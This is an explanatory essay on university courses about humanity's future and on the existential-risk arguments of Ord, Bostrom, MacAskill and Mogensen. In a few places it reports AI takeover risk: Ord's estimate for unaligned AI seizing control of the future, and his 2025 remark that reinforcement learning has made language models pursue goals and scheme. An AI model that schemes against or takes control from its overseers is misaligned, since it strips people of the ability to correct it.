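# The Future of Humanity as a University Course: Long-Run Risks from Technology and the Ethics of Future Generations

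## What a course on the future of humanity teaches

In a university course on the future of humanity, students study how technology could end or transform human life and what people alive now owe to people who may live later. Philosophers teach many of these courses, and doctors, physicists and biologists teach others. Ohio State University has one called "The Future of Humanity" (PHILOS 2340). A 2025 request to offer it online includes a sample syllabus for autumn 2026. The syllabus is only a plan, but it gives a fair idea of what a philosophy department includes in such a course.

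The unit on climate change covers the non-identity problem. A century of high emissions changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer the heat would never have existed under a cleaner policy, which makes it hard to say whom the emissions harmed. The unit on population growth covers population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Ten billion people whose lives rate 8 on a welfare scale have a total welfare of 80 billion, while twenty billion whose lives rate 5 have a total of 100 billion. Someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must prefer the second population, despite its lower average. Repeatedly trading a higher average for a larger total leads to what the British philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living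 would be better than a smaller one that lives very well.

Two units, on algorithmic bias and automation, cover problems that already exist. Algorithmic bias is the tendency of decision-making software to treat some groups worse than others, often because it learned from records of past decisions. Automation is the use of machines to do work that people were paid to do. Neither threatens the species, and a course on humanity's future could leave both out. The unit on surveillance includes the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless states gain much stronger powers to police and to cooperate. If the hypothesis is right, mass surveillance is a possible remedy as well as a threat. The remaining units cover human enhancement, uploading (copying a person's mind into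 a computer) and superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain), all of which make it less obvious who counts as part of "humanity".

Other departments teach similar surveys, covering one technology after another. The University of New Hampshire's *PHIL 424 (H01)* (2025), an honours class of twenty, has the same main title as Ohio State's course. It ranges from genetic engineering and advanced weaponry to alien contact and life as an interplanetary species. The university listed it again for the autumn as *PHIL 424H (H01)* (2025). In the University of North Carolina's *AI and the Future of Humanity*, students discuss whether large language models pose an existential threat, whether a computer program can have moral rights, and whether parents may engineer their babies.

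### A seminar built on moral theory

In autumn 2023, Adam Elga co-taught an upper-level philosophy seminar on the subject at Princeton. Only one of its eleven weeks was about a particular technology. Most of the others were about how to reason when the stakes are very high and little is known.

The course opened with *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, and with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Suppose a health ministry can spend a sum on patients this year or on laboratories that might detect a new pandemic decades from now. A longtermist need not always choose the laboratories, but she insists that people who will live in 2300 count in the decision and that improving their prospects is a high priority. Strong longtermism is the bolder view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important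 decisions today. In the fourth week, students read Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for strong longtermism alongside a paper by Emma Curran on the complaints that future people could bring.

The tool underneath all this is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say a health agency can fund one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping an outbreak that would kill 20,000 people, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value in lives saved is

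(0.01 × 20,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 200.

So the gamble has twice the expected value of the sure thing, although ninety-nine times out of a hundred it saves nobody.

Many people can accept that. But if the chance falls to one in a million and the lives at stake rise to a billion, the expected value goes up to 1,000 lives, ten times the sure thing, even though the money will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if a big enough prize can always outweigh a guaranteed good, however small the chance of winning it. The Princeton seminar spent its fifth week on this problem. The core reading included Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", in which an unarmed mugger talks his victim into handing over a wallet by promising an absurdly large reward, and a chapter in which Larry Temkin warns that expected utility theory can lead its users badly astray. Hayden Wilkinson's defence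 of fanaticism was optional reading.

Week six covers cluelessness, a different worry about the same sum. A small act, such as delaying a stranger in the street, can shift when he conceives a child, and over centuries that changes the identities of many people. Nobody can say whether those effects are good or bad. One reply is that unknowable effects are as likely to help as to harm, so they cancel out. Greaves accepts something like this for trivial acts but finds it much weaker for policies when there are real reasons to expect large distant benefits and other real reasons to expect large distant harms. This is awkward for longtermists, because such policies interest them most.

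The course also spent a week on the procreation asymmetry, the judgement that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones for their own sake. Another two weeks covered how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. For the week on AI, the instructors paired Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk with an essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that questions whether avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority.

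The course offered little evidence about the dangers themselves. The instructors highly recommended the two chapters of *The Precipice* on human-made risks but did not require them. Catastrophic pandemics and great-power conflict appeared only in the further readings, and neither nuclear war nor climate change had its own week. A student could finish the course with a firm opinion on whether a one-in-a-million chance should influence her decisions, but no opinion on how likely a given danger is.

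A course can teach the two halves together. In *The End of the World*, a seminar at the University of Southern California, Russell (2021) started with catastrophes and the choice between preventing them and helping people alive today, then taught expected utility theory as a way of thinking about that choice.

### Courses that go risk by risk

At Stanford, the physician Stephen Luby and the climate scholar Paul Edwards built a first-year course, "Preventing Human Extinction", around scenarios that could end or nearly end humanity within a hundred years. Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, from the spring of 2020, lists the threats as nuclear war, infectious disease, climate change and malevolent uses of artificial intelligence. The course brings in philosophy mainly by studying why people reason badly about such threats. Availability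 bias, for instance, leads people to give more weight to what comes to mind easily, and so less to something like nuclear winter. Luby and Edwards assign fiction partly to correct for this. They also teach students to distrust the "silver bullet", the single heroic fix seen in films, and to look for "silver buckshot", many partial measures used together.

The University of Chicago course "Are We Doomed?" had nine threats on its syllabus when UChicago News reported on it. Daniel Holz, a physicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, taught it with the sociologist James Evans. The class met once a week for almost three hours, with visiting lecturers such as the astronomer Martin Rees and at least an hour of discussion. Much of the students' work was creative. One group made a board game in which players pass through disasters on the way to becoming a spacefaring civilisation.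 An earlier class produced a portfolio of doomsday bunkers and a version of *Goodnight Moon* "Adapted for Doom".

MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025) has the most detailed reading list of the three. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter opened the course by arguing that the present way of life cannot last. At current rates of growth, they say, humanity would be using every atom in the galaxy in under 10,000 years. Their arithmetic is correct. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 10^86 times larger after 10,000 years, and the galaxy has fewer than about 10^70 atoms. The galaxy is also more than 50,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach its far side in that time. Esvelt and Specter conclude that either catastrophe or radical transformation is coming, but the arithmetic shows only that growth must stop or change its nature at some point. A gentle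 slowdown over a thousand years would also be consistent with it.

The later weeks were organized by subject. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks was the guest for the week on nuclear weapons, and students tried a simulator of nuclear blasts. The week on biology covered engineered pandemics, mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) and whether scientists should publish what they learn about dangerous viruses. The AI readings included Dario Amodei's hopeful "Machines of Loving Grace" and Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like". Students also studied energy and geoengineering, surveillance and tyranny, and mental health, which was included on the ground that misery makes it hard for people to cooperate. They wrote opinion pieces and completed a project.

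That reading list does not include Parfit, *The Precipice* or anything on population ethics. Much of the course works without them, since nobody needs a theory of possible people to want to avoid a nuclear war. The gap matters when two good aims compete for the same money, such as a vaccine for a disease that kills people now and a shelter that would help only if nearly everyone else had died. Choosing the shelter requires a view about how much later generations count, and whether people who would otherwise never be born count at all.

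### What counts as an existential catastrophe

While COVID-19 was emptying the Stanford campus, Luby and Edwards told their students that it was not an existential threat. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of very great harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of all people and then ended. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is the risk of one. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by their outcome. Humans may go extinct, for example because of an engineered virus, or civilisation may collapse for good, for example if a war leaves scattered groups who can never rebuild. Civilisation may also survive in a terrible and permanent form, such as a world dictatorship that can never be removed.

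*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three steps, in which a disaster starts to cause damage, reaches global scale, and finally reaches everyone. People can stop it at the first step through prevention, at the second through response, and at the third through resilience. The third step makes extinction a separate subject from global catastrophe, since courses on global catastrophe can stop at the second.

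Bostrom (2002) popularized the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*. He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counts even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

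He also means probability in the subjective sense, as a best estimate from what people know at the time. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. It was an existential risk all the same, on Bostrom's usage, because nobody could then be sure. (The same scare was on the MIT reading list.)

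Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His definition refers to humanity and Bostrom's to intelligent life that began on Earth, but on this point their views are closer than their wording. If machines replaced people and flourished, Bostrom's first clause would not apply, while Ord's wording seems to count the loss. However, Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord says he does not mean to exclude animals, the environment or successors to *Homo sapiens*. By 2013 Bostrom himself was describing existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity.

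Bostrom and Ord differ more in the cases they list. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster in 2002 is the "crunch", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Read literally, that includes a peaceful, comfortable civilisation of ordinary people that lasts for millions of years. Ord's list has no obvious heading for such a world, since it is not extinct, collapsed or terrible, but a reader who thinks the lost possibilities were immense could still bring it under his definition. Whether it counts therefore depends largely on what "potential" includes, which is partly a judgement about which futures are worth having. *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2022) lists precise definition and room for differing values among the field's unsolved problems.

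A more technical difficulty is deciding when humanity's potential has been destroyed. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100, and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is 90. A world dictatorship then takes over, with a 5 per cent chance of ever falling. Strictly, humanity's potential survives, because the good future is still possible, but the expected value drops from 90 to 5. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed a definition in terms of expected value, which would count the takeover as a catastrophe on the day it happened. It used the same idea to define "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* sets out the choice between judging an event by the prospects it leaves and judging it by how things turn out. If the dictatorship happened to fall after a century,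 the first method would still count the takeover as a catastrophe, and the second would not.

### Where the subject came from

Much of the moral theory goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Its fourth part contains both the non-identity problem and the repugnant conclusion, and the Princeton seminar assigned pages from it as core reading. Near the end of the book, Parfit also claimed that going from a war that kills 99 per cent of people to one that kills everyone is a greater loss than going from peace to the first war. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie devoted a whole book to extinction, *The End of the World* (1996). He surveyed the dangers and defended the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that the end is likelier to be near than we would otherwise think. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom complained that little systematic work existed.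 The paper is dated in places. For example, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his rough ranking of ways to go extinct, above nuclear war, but the courses at Ohio State, Princeton and MIT now have no unit on it.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with a staff of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits it with the concept of existential risk. Bostrom had published his paper on the concept three years before he founded the institute, when he was at Yale, but the institute turned the idea into a field of research, and Ord wrote *The Precipice* there. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.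 The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a harsher phrase, "gradual suffocation", from the final report by Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers. Both accounts come from the institute's side. A forum post, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, reproduces part of the university's statement, which called the decision difficult and praised the institute's contribution.

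By then the subject no longer depended on one building in Oxford. Stafforini's *Courses on longtermism* lists fourteen courses, including ones taught by Shelly Kagan at Yale, Simon Friederich at Groningen and Ord at Oxford. The list has no dates, so readers can't tell from it which courses still run. Brown University offered Ryan Doody's "Are We Doomed? Ethics, Economics and the Future" in spring 2026; he first taught a version of it in 2021. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Existential threats and future languages*, the students read *The Precipice*, discuss recent AI policy and examine longtermism. Doody told the paper that he was not concerned with whether they ended up believing in longtermism.

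## Toby Ord's view of the present as humanity's most dangerous period

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, worked on global poverty before he took up the subject of extinction. He has advised the World Health Organization, and he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that he was slow to turn to the future because there was so much suffering in the present. He came to think that the risks to humanity's future are just as urgent and even more neglected, and that future people may be less able to protect themselves than the poorest people alive today.

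### The argument of *The Precipice*

The book begins with the growth of human power. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and for most of that time people could do little damage beyond their own surroundings. About 10,000 years ago, farming began to cut the land needed to feed each person by a factor of a hundred, which let bands of foragers grow into cities and states. Science and industry later added far more power, both to improve life and to destroy it. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and Ord thinks the risks people create for themselves then overtook natural ones, such as asteroids and volcanoes. He calls the period since then the Precipice. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he compared it to a narrow ledge, with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other, that humanity can't step back from and has to walk to the end of.

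Ord thinks that humanity's wisdom, by which he means maturity, coordination and foresight, has grown much more slowly than its power. His main example is from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American warship dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, so the crew did not know whether war had begun. It was at least 45°C inside and men were passing out. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. B-59 happened to carry the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing.

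The episode is good evidence that people who were stressed and poorly informed have controlled nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that humanity narrowly escaped an existential catastrophe, since survivors could recover even from a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people.

Ord argues that this period cannot last long. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving four centuries without one, a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten, and less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Ord therefore expects that within the next few centuries humanity will either reduce the risk or suffer such a catastrophe.

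If humanity survives, it could live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, since the planet should remain habitable for that long, and it might last trillions of years if people reached other stars. Ord therefore thinks protecting humanity's future is the defining task of the present age.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a stage in a civilisation's history the "time of perils". Philosophers now use the phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Ord's argument depends on both claims. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century for ever, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries, and there would be no vast future to protect. His optimism that the risk will fall is therefore a premise of his argument, and this assumption is explicit in formal models of the time of perils.

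### Five reasons to care

Ord gives five reasons for taking existential risk seriously, based on the present, the future, the past, humanity's character and its place in the universe. He thinks the loss of the future is the most important. The other four help his case because many readers doubt that people who might never exist matter morally.

The case for reducing the risk of human extinction can rest on people alive today, without a theory of future generations. An event that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, so a programme that lowered the chance of such an event by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 existing lives in expectation.

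The argument from the future is that an existential catastrophe would also prevent nearly all the good lives that could have followed. Ord follows Parfit's comparison of the two wars, which The New York Review of Books uses to introduce him. A reader who thinks nothing is lost when a happy person never exists will reject most of this argument. She may still accept part of it, because a permanent dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe and billions of real people would live under it. But she would then face the non-identity problem, since the dictatorship would also affect which people were born.

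The past gives a different kind of reason to prevent extinction. Roughly a hundred billion people lived before us, and extinction would destroy the languages, poetry, knowledge and unfinished projects they left. The duty to preserve these is owed to the dead, or perhaps to the things they made. Someone must be around to inherit them, but the argument doesn't depend on adding up the heirs' welfare.

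In his appeal to character, Ord treats humanity as a single, very long-lived agent and asks about its virtues. On this view, a species that gambles with its whole future is imprudent, and a generation that puts all later ones at risk for its own benefit lacks patience. Ord allows that these "civilisational virtues" might matter in themselves or just help to diagnose what is going wrong. If they only help with diagnosis, they don't add a reason to protect humanity's future. The complaint about patience also seems to depend on later generations having some claim on us, so it is not fully independent of the case from the future.

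The last reason is cosmic significance. If there is no life elsewhere, humans may be the only beings in the universe who can work out what is right and act on it. Ord told Fitch that the brightening sun will kill the biosphere in about a billion years unless somebody intervenes, and that chimpanzees will not intervene. He sees humanity as a steward of value, including value that lies outside humans. A person could accept this argument without counting future human lives, but it is much weaker if aliens exist.

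Only the case from the future depends entirely on counting future lives, and it is also the one that makes the stakes astronomical. The other four can give good reasons to think extinction would be terrible, but they don't establish how much to spend on preventing it. Based on the case from the present alone, work on existential risk has to compete with malaria nets on cost-effectiveness.

### The table of risks

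Ord's estimates cover all forms of existential catastrophe, including permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, in the hundred years after the book's publication.

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **about 1 in 10,000** |
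| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risks** | **about 1 in 6** |
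| **Total** | **about 1 in 6** |

Unaligned artificial intelligence is AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and Ord mainly has in mind a system that takes control of the future. The "other" row includes permanent dystopias and nanotechnology. The rows add up to about 19 per cent, slightly more than 1 in 6, a difference that rounding can explain.

These numbers are Ord's own judgements. He told Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials to measure how often something with a 1 per cent chance happens. But there is only one Earth, and there have been no existential catastrophes to count. Ord therefore uses what he calls evidential probabilities, his best estimates from the available evidence. He says each number could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range for AI of about 1 in 30 to about 3 in 10.

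Ord also assumes in his estimates that society will respond to the risks, taking a danger more seriously as it grows. His figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is so low partly because he expects governments to worry about it, so it is not a reason for them to stop.

Natural risks are the easiest to check because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of them. If the natural risk had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million, but at 1 in 10,000 it would have been 82 per cent. Our own survival is slightly suspect as evidence, since nobody would be here to observe the outcome if humanity had died out. But a typical species lasts around a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which also suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

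No such record exists for the risks that dominate the table. Without AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows, the total falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 300. That is still far above the natural level, so Ord can defend his claim that something changed after 1945. But the much stronger claim that humanity faces odds like Russian roulette depends on predictions about technologies that were immature or unknown when he wrote.

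The table also understates the importance of war. In Fitch's interview, Ord estimates that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if people could rule out war between great powers. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1 in 60, many times his figure for nuclear war. The estimate is higher because war also makes other dangers worse, for example by pushing rival states to build weapons they would not otherwise build. Ord calls things that worsen other dangers risk factors, and he considers climate change another.

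Some researchers want better methods than one person's judgement. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best way to estimate such risks, but recommends wider use of structured expert surveys. It also criticises the field for still citing badly made estimates when better ones exist. The blog series *Exaggerating the risks* argues that several leading estimates are too high, and devotes a part to Ord's treatment of biological risk.

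### What Ord has changed since 2020

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He gave no new estimates because he had rounded his earlier ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed enough to alter them.

Ord thought the existential risk from climate change had gone down. Emissions were no longer on the worst of the standard pathways, the one behind many of the direst predictions. Climate scientists had also narrowed their likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He points out that people lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would have been, whereas the research on warming showed that the risk had been lower all along.

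Nuclear risk had gone up. In the book, Ord had called a great-power war within the decade "almost unthinkable", but Russia had since invaded Ukraine. The last big arms treaty between America and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. Ord said his original figure was so low because he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

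Ord found mixed progress on pandemics. Scientists developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected the first to take at least two. However, governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and laboratories kept making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

Developments in AI were also mixed. The most advanced systems of 2019 were game-playing agents with no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which were trained on a large part of everything people have written and were not inherently agents. Ord thought this meant that the scenario in his book no longer applied directly, and that the problem was now less about teaching AI human values than about getting it to act on them. On the negative side, the largest companies in the world were now racing one another.

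Part of this reassurance did not last. According to the summary of a November 2025 podcast, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord now says that reinforcement learning (training by reward) has made language models seek goals and even scheme. His estimate of the total risk seems unchanged, as The Generalist still gives it as roughly one in six in its introduction to another interview with him.

### Existential security and the long reflection

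Ord's plan for humanity has three stages. The first is to reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. That means dealing with the present dangers, which he compares to putting out fires, and building the norms, treaties and institutions that prevent new ones. Both parts are necessary. If people in each century only cut that century's risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 60, humanity would still probably suffer an existential catastrophe within about 4,200 years.

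Among other institutional changes, Ord suggests appointing representatives for future generations, perhaps with seats in a legislature. These representatives couldn't ask their constituents what they want, but Ord thinks the answer is fairly clear in some cases, such as climate change.

The second stage is the long reflection. Once humanity is safe, it could take its time, perhaps centuries, to work out what to do with its future. Ord told Fitch that people would have to decide, for instance, how to govern other planets and how far to let humans alter their bodies and minds. He imagines a public conversation that anyone may join, while everyone else gets on with life. Humanity would begin the third stage, achieving its potential, only after this reflection, because Ord thinks a hasty choice about any of these questions could be permanent.

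It is hard to see how anyone would keep the first stage from spoiling the second. Institutions that must never fail need a lot of power over what people build and study. If they have enough power to keep risk low for a million years, they may also have enough to make a bad government permanent, which is one of the catastrophes they are supposed to prevent. Ord acknowledged this danger in the same interview, saying that protective institutions might overreach without anyone noticing and reduce humanity's potential in a different way. He called this an enduring challenge.

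### Is the present really special?

Parfit, like Ord, thought that "we live during the hinge of history", but he gave little argument for it. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make the claim precise enough to test and concluded that it is probably false. Like Parfit and Ord, he still wants the world to do more to prevent extinction.

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. Under this definition, the hinge of history claim is that we are among the very most influential people out of the astronomical number who will ever live. He chose the definition because it bears on whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it and spend it later. Money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years,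 so an altruist who cares about the long run seems to have good reason to wait, unless the opportunities now are exceptional.

MacAskill's main argument is about base rates. He argues that before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as random members of the human race. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising even that to 1 in 10 would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill says that a decent randomised trial may give a factor of about 3, while the case for the time of perils consists of informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet.

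He also finds the claim fishy. If the cards in a shuffled pack come out in perfect order, you should suspect the shuffle. Similarly, if you conclude that you live at the most important moment ever, you should suspect your reasoning. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told his king that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The unification was hugely important, but few people would now call it the hinge of all history.

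MacAskill also argues that we should expect our descendants to use resources better than we can, because knowledge and morals have improved over the centuries and will probably go on improving. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. It would have been better for that person to pass money on to us than to spend it on what seemed good at the time.

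He grants that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and the economy is growing too fast to continue at that rate for 10,000 years. He calls the growth argument the strongest on the other side, because people are more likely to discover whichever technologies decide the future during a period of fast invention. But these facts would be just as true in two hundred years, so they don't single out people alive today.

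Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had addressed a different hypothesis from Parfit and Ord's. In MacAskill's version, an astronomical number of people *will* live. If we knew that, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. But Parfit and Ord call this time critical because survival is in doubt.

The obvious fix is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but Mogensen shows that the base-rate argument then loses most of its strength. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions, counting those alive now. The prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*), which can be very different from 1/E(*N*), one divided by the average of *N*. Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000,000. Its average is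 about 500,000, so 1/E(*N*) is about 1 in 500,000, but E(1/*N*) is about one half because there is a one-half chance that 1/*N* is 1.

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The prior is then at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion. It is still low, mostly because the question concerns only a million people among billions. If you ask instead whether this *generation* is more influential than any still to come, the same reasoning gives a prior of at least 1 in 10, since no later generation could be more influential if this one is the last.

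This seems to me decisive against the astronomical version of the argument, though the 10 per cent has to come from somewhere.

Anyone who concludes from a table of risk estimates like Ord's that the present is humanity's most dangerous period still has to answer MacAskill's worry that people reason badly about the importance of their own time.

Mogensen also objects to the argument from the past because MacAskill never makes clear what counts as spending or investing. By MacAskill's definition, using your time to recruit more altruists is investing, yet he seems to treat changing a society's values as spending. The comparison is also incomplete. If the good people can do by spending had risen steadily since 1600, but the good they can do by investing had risen just as fast, the upward trend would give no reason to wait.

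Ord could be right about how dangerous this century is even if MacAskill is right about its influence. A century can be the riskiest in history yet offer few good ways to reduce the risk, in which case a donor might do better to save her money for later. But she would have to allow for the chance that nobody will be left to spend it, which is serious over 200 years on Ord's figures.

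## Nick Bostrom's view of what technology could win or destroy

Nick Bostrom's early case for caring about humanity's survival rested almost entirely on one of the five reasons Ord gives, the size of the future that could be lost. He later turned to how a civilisation could survive its own inventions, and most recently to what new technology could do for people already alive.

### The cost of delay

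Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the fact that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people, so every year before humanity spreads into space reduces the number of people who could ever live.

Bostrom estimates how many for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. He takes from earlier work an estimate that machines built around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain performs about 10^17. If minds can run as software, the number of people who could live at once is

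10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 for every second.

Some readers will doubt that a computer could have a mind, so Bostrom repeats the calculation for biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. Bostrom says the exact figures don't matter, only that they are huge.

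Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. A delay would take away a small part of humanity's future, while an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if the future lasted only one billion, 1 per cent of it would be ten million years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth as much as reaching that future ten million years sooner, and Bostrom says it is worth more.

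A research programme might bring space settlement forward by 50 years but raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. Over a billion-year future, that added risk is an expected loss of 100 years, twice what the programme gains. People can realistically speed up or slow down progress by only years or decades, so Bostrom thinks almost any effect on the probability of success matters more than speed. He says a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

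*Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, points out that Bostrom used the term "astronomical waste" to mean the loss caused by delay. Many writers now use it to mean the loss that extinction would cause.

The argument does not require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, good character or beauty can accept it if a large part of what she values adds up across people and doesn't count for much less because it comes later. She must also accept that creating an extra happy person makes the world better. Bostrom gave a separate answer for people who reject this, and in 2026 he devoted a paper to their point of view.

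### Maxipok

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned the conclusion into a rule for making decisions. He also replaced his 2002 classification of existential disasters with one based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or it might survive but stagnate for ever, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. It might reach maturity in a badly flawed form, such as a world run by brilliant machines without conscious experiences. Or it might reach maturity in good condition and then ruin what it had built.

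Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the stakes leaves out space travel and software minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there could be 10^16 more lives of about a century each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If people settle space and minds can run on computers, his estimate rises to about 10^52 lives. Some philosophers distrust any calculation that multiplies such large stakes by such small probabilities.

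Bostrom's rule, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. Suppose a government must choose between two ways of regulating a dangerous technology. The first gives an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and reaching a future worth 100, while the second gives a 79 per cent chance of avoiding it and reaching a future worth 110. Maxipok favours the first policy, although its expected value is 80 and the second's is about 87.

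Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and the example shows why it can't be more than that. It works well when the futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good, or when nobody knows how to make one better than another. His broad definition of catastrophe makes those futures more similar in value, because it counts a survivable but badly stunted future as a catastrophe. But maxipok is the wrong rule for people who think a free, kind civilisation would be worth a hundred times as much as a merely adequate one.

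### The urn of inventions

Maxipok is the principle that people should avoid catastrophe, but it doesn't specify how. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered how much a civilisation might have to change to survive its own discoveries.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he puts down mostly to luck. People have become very good at inventing technologies, but they have no way to un-invent them.

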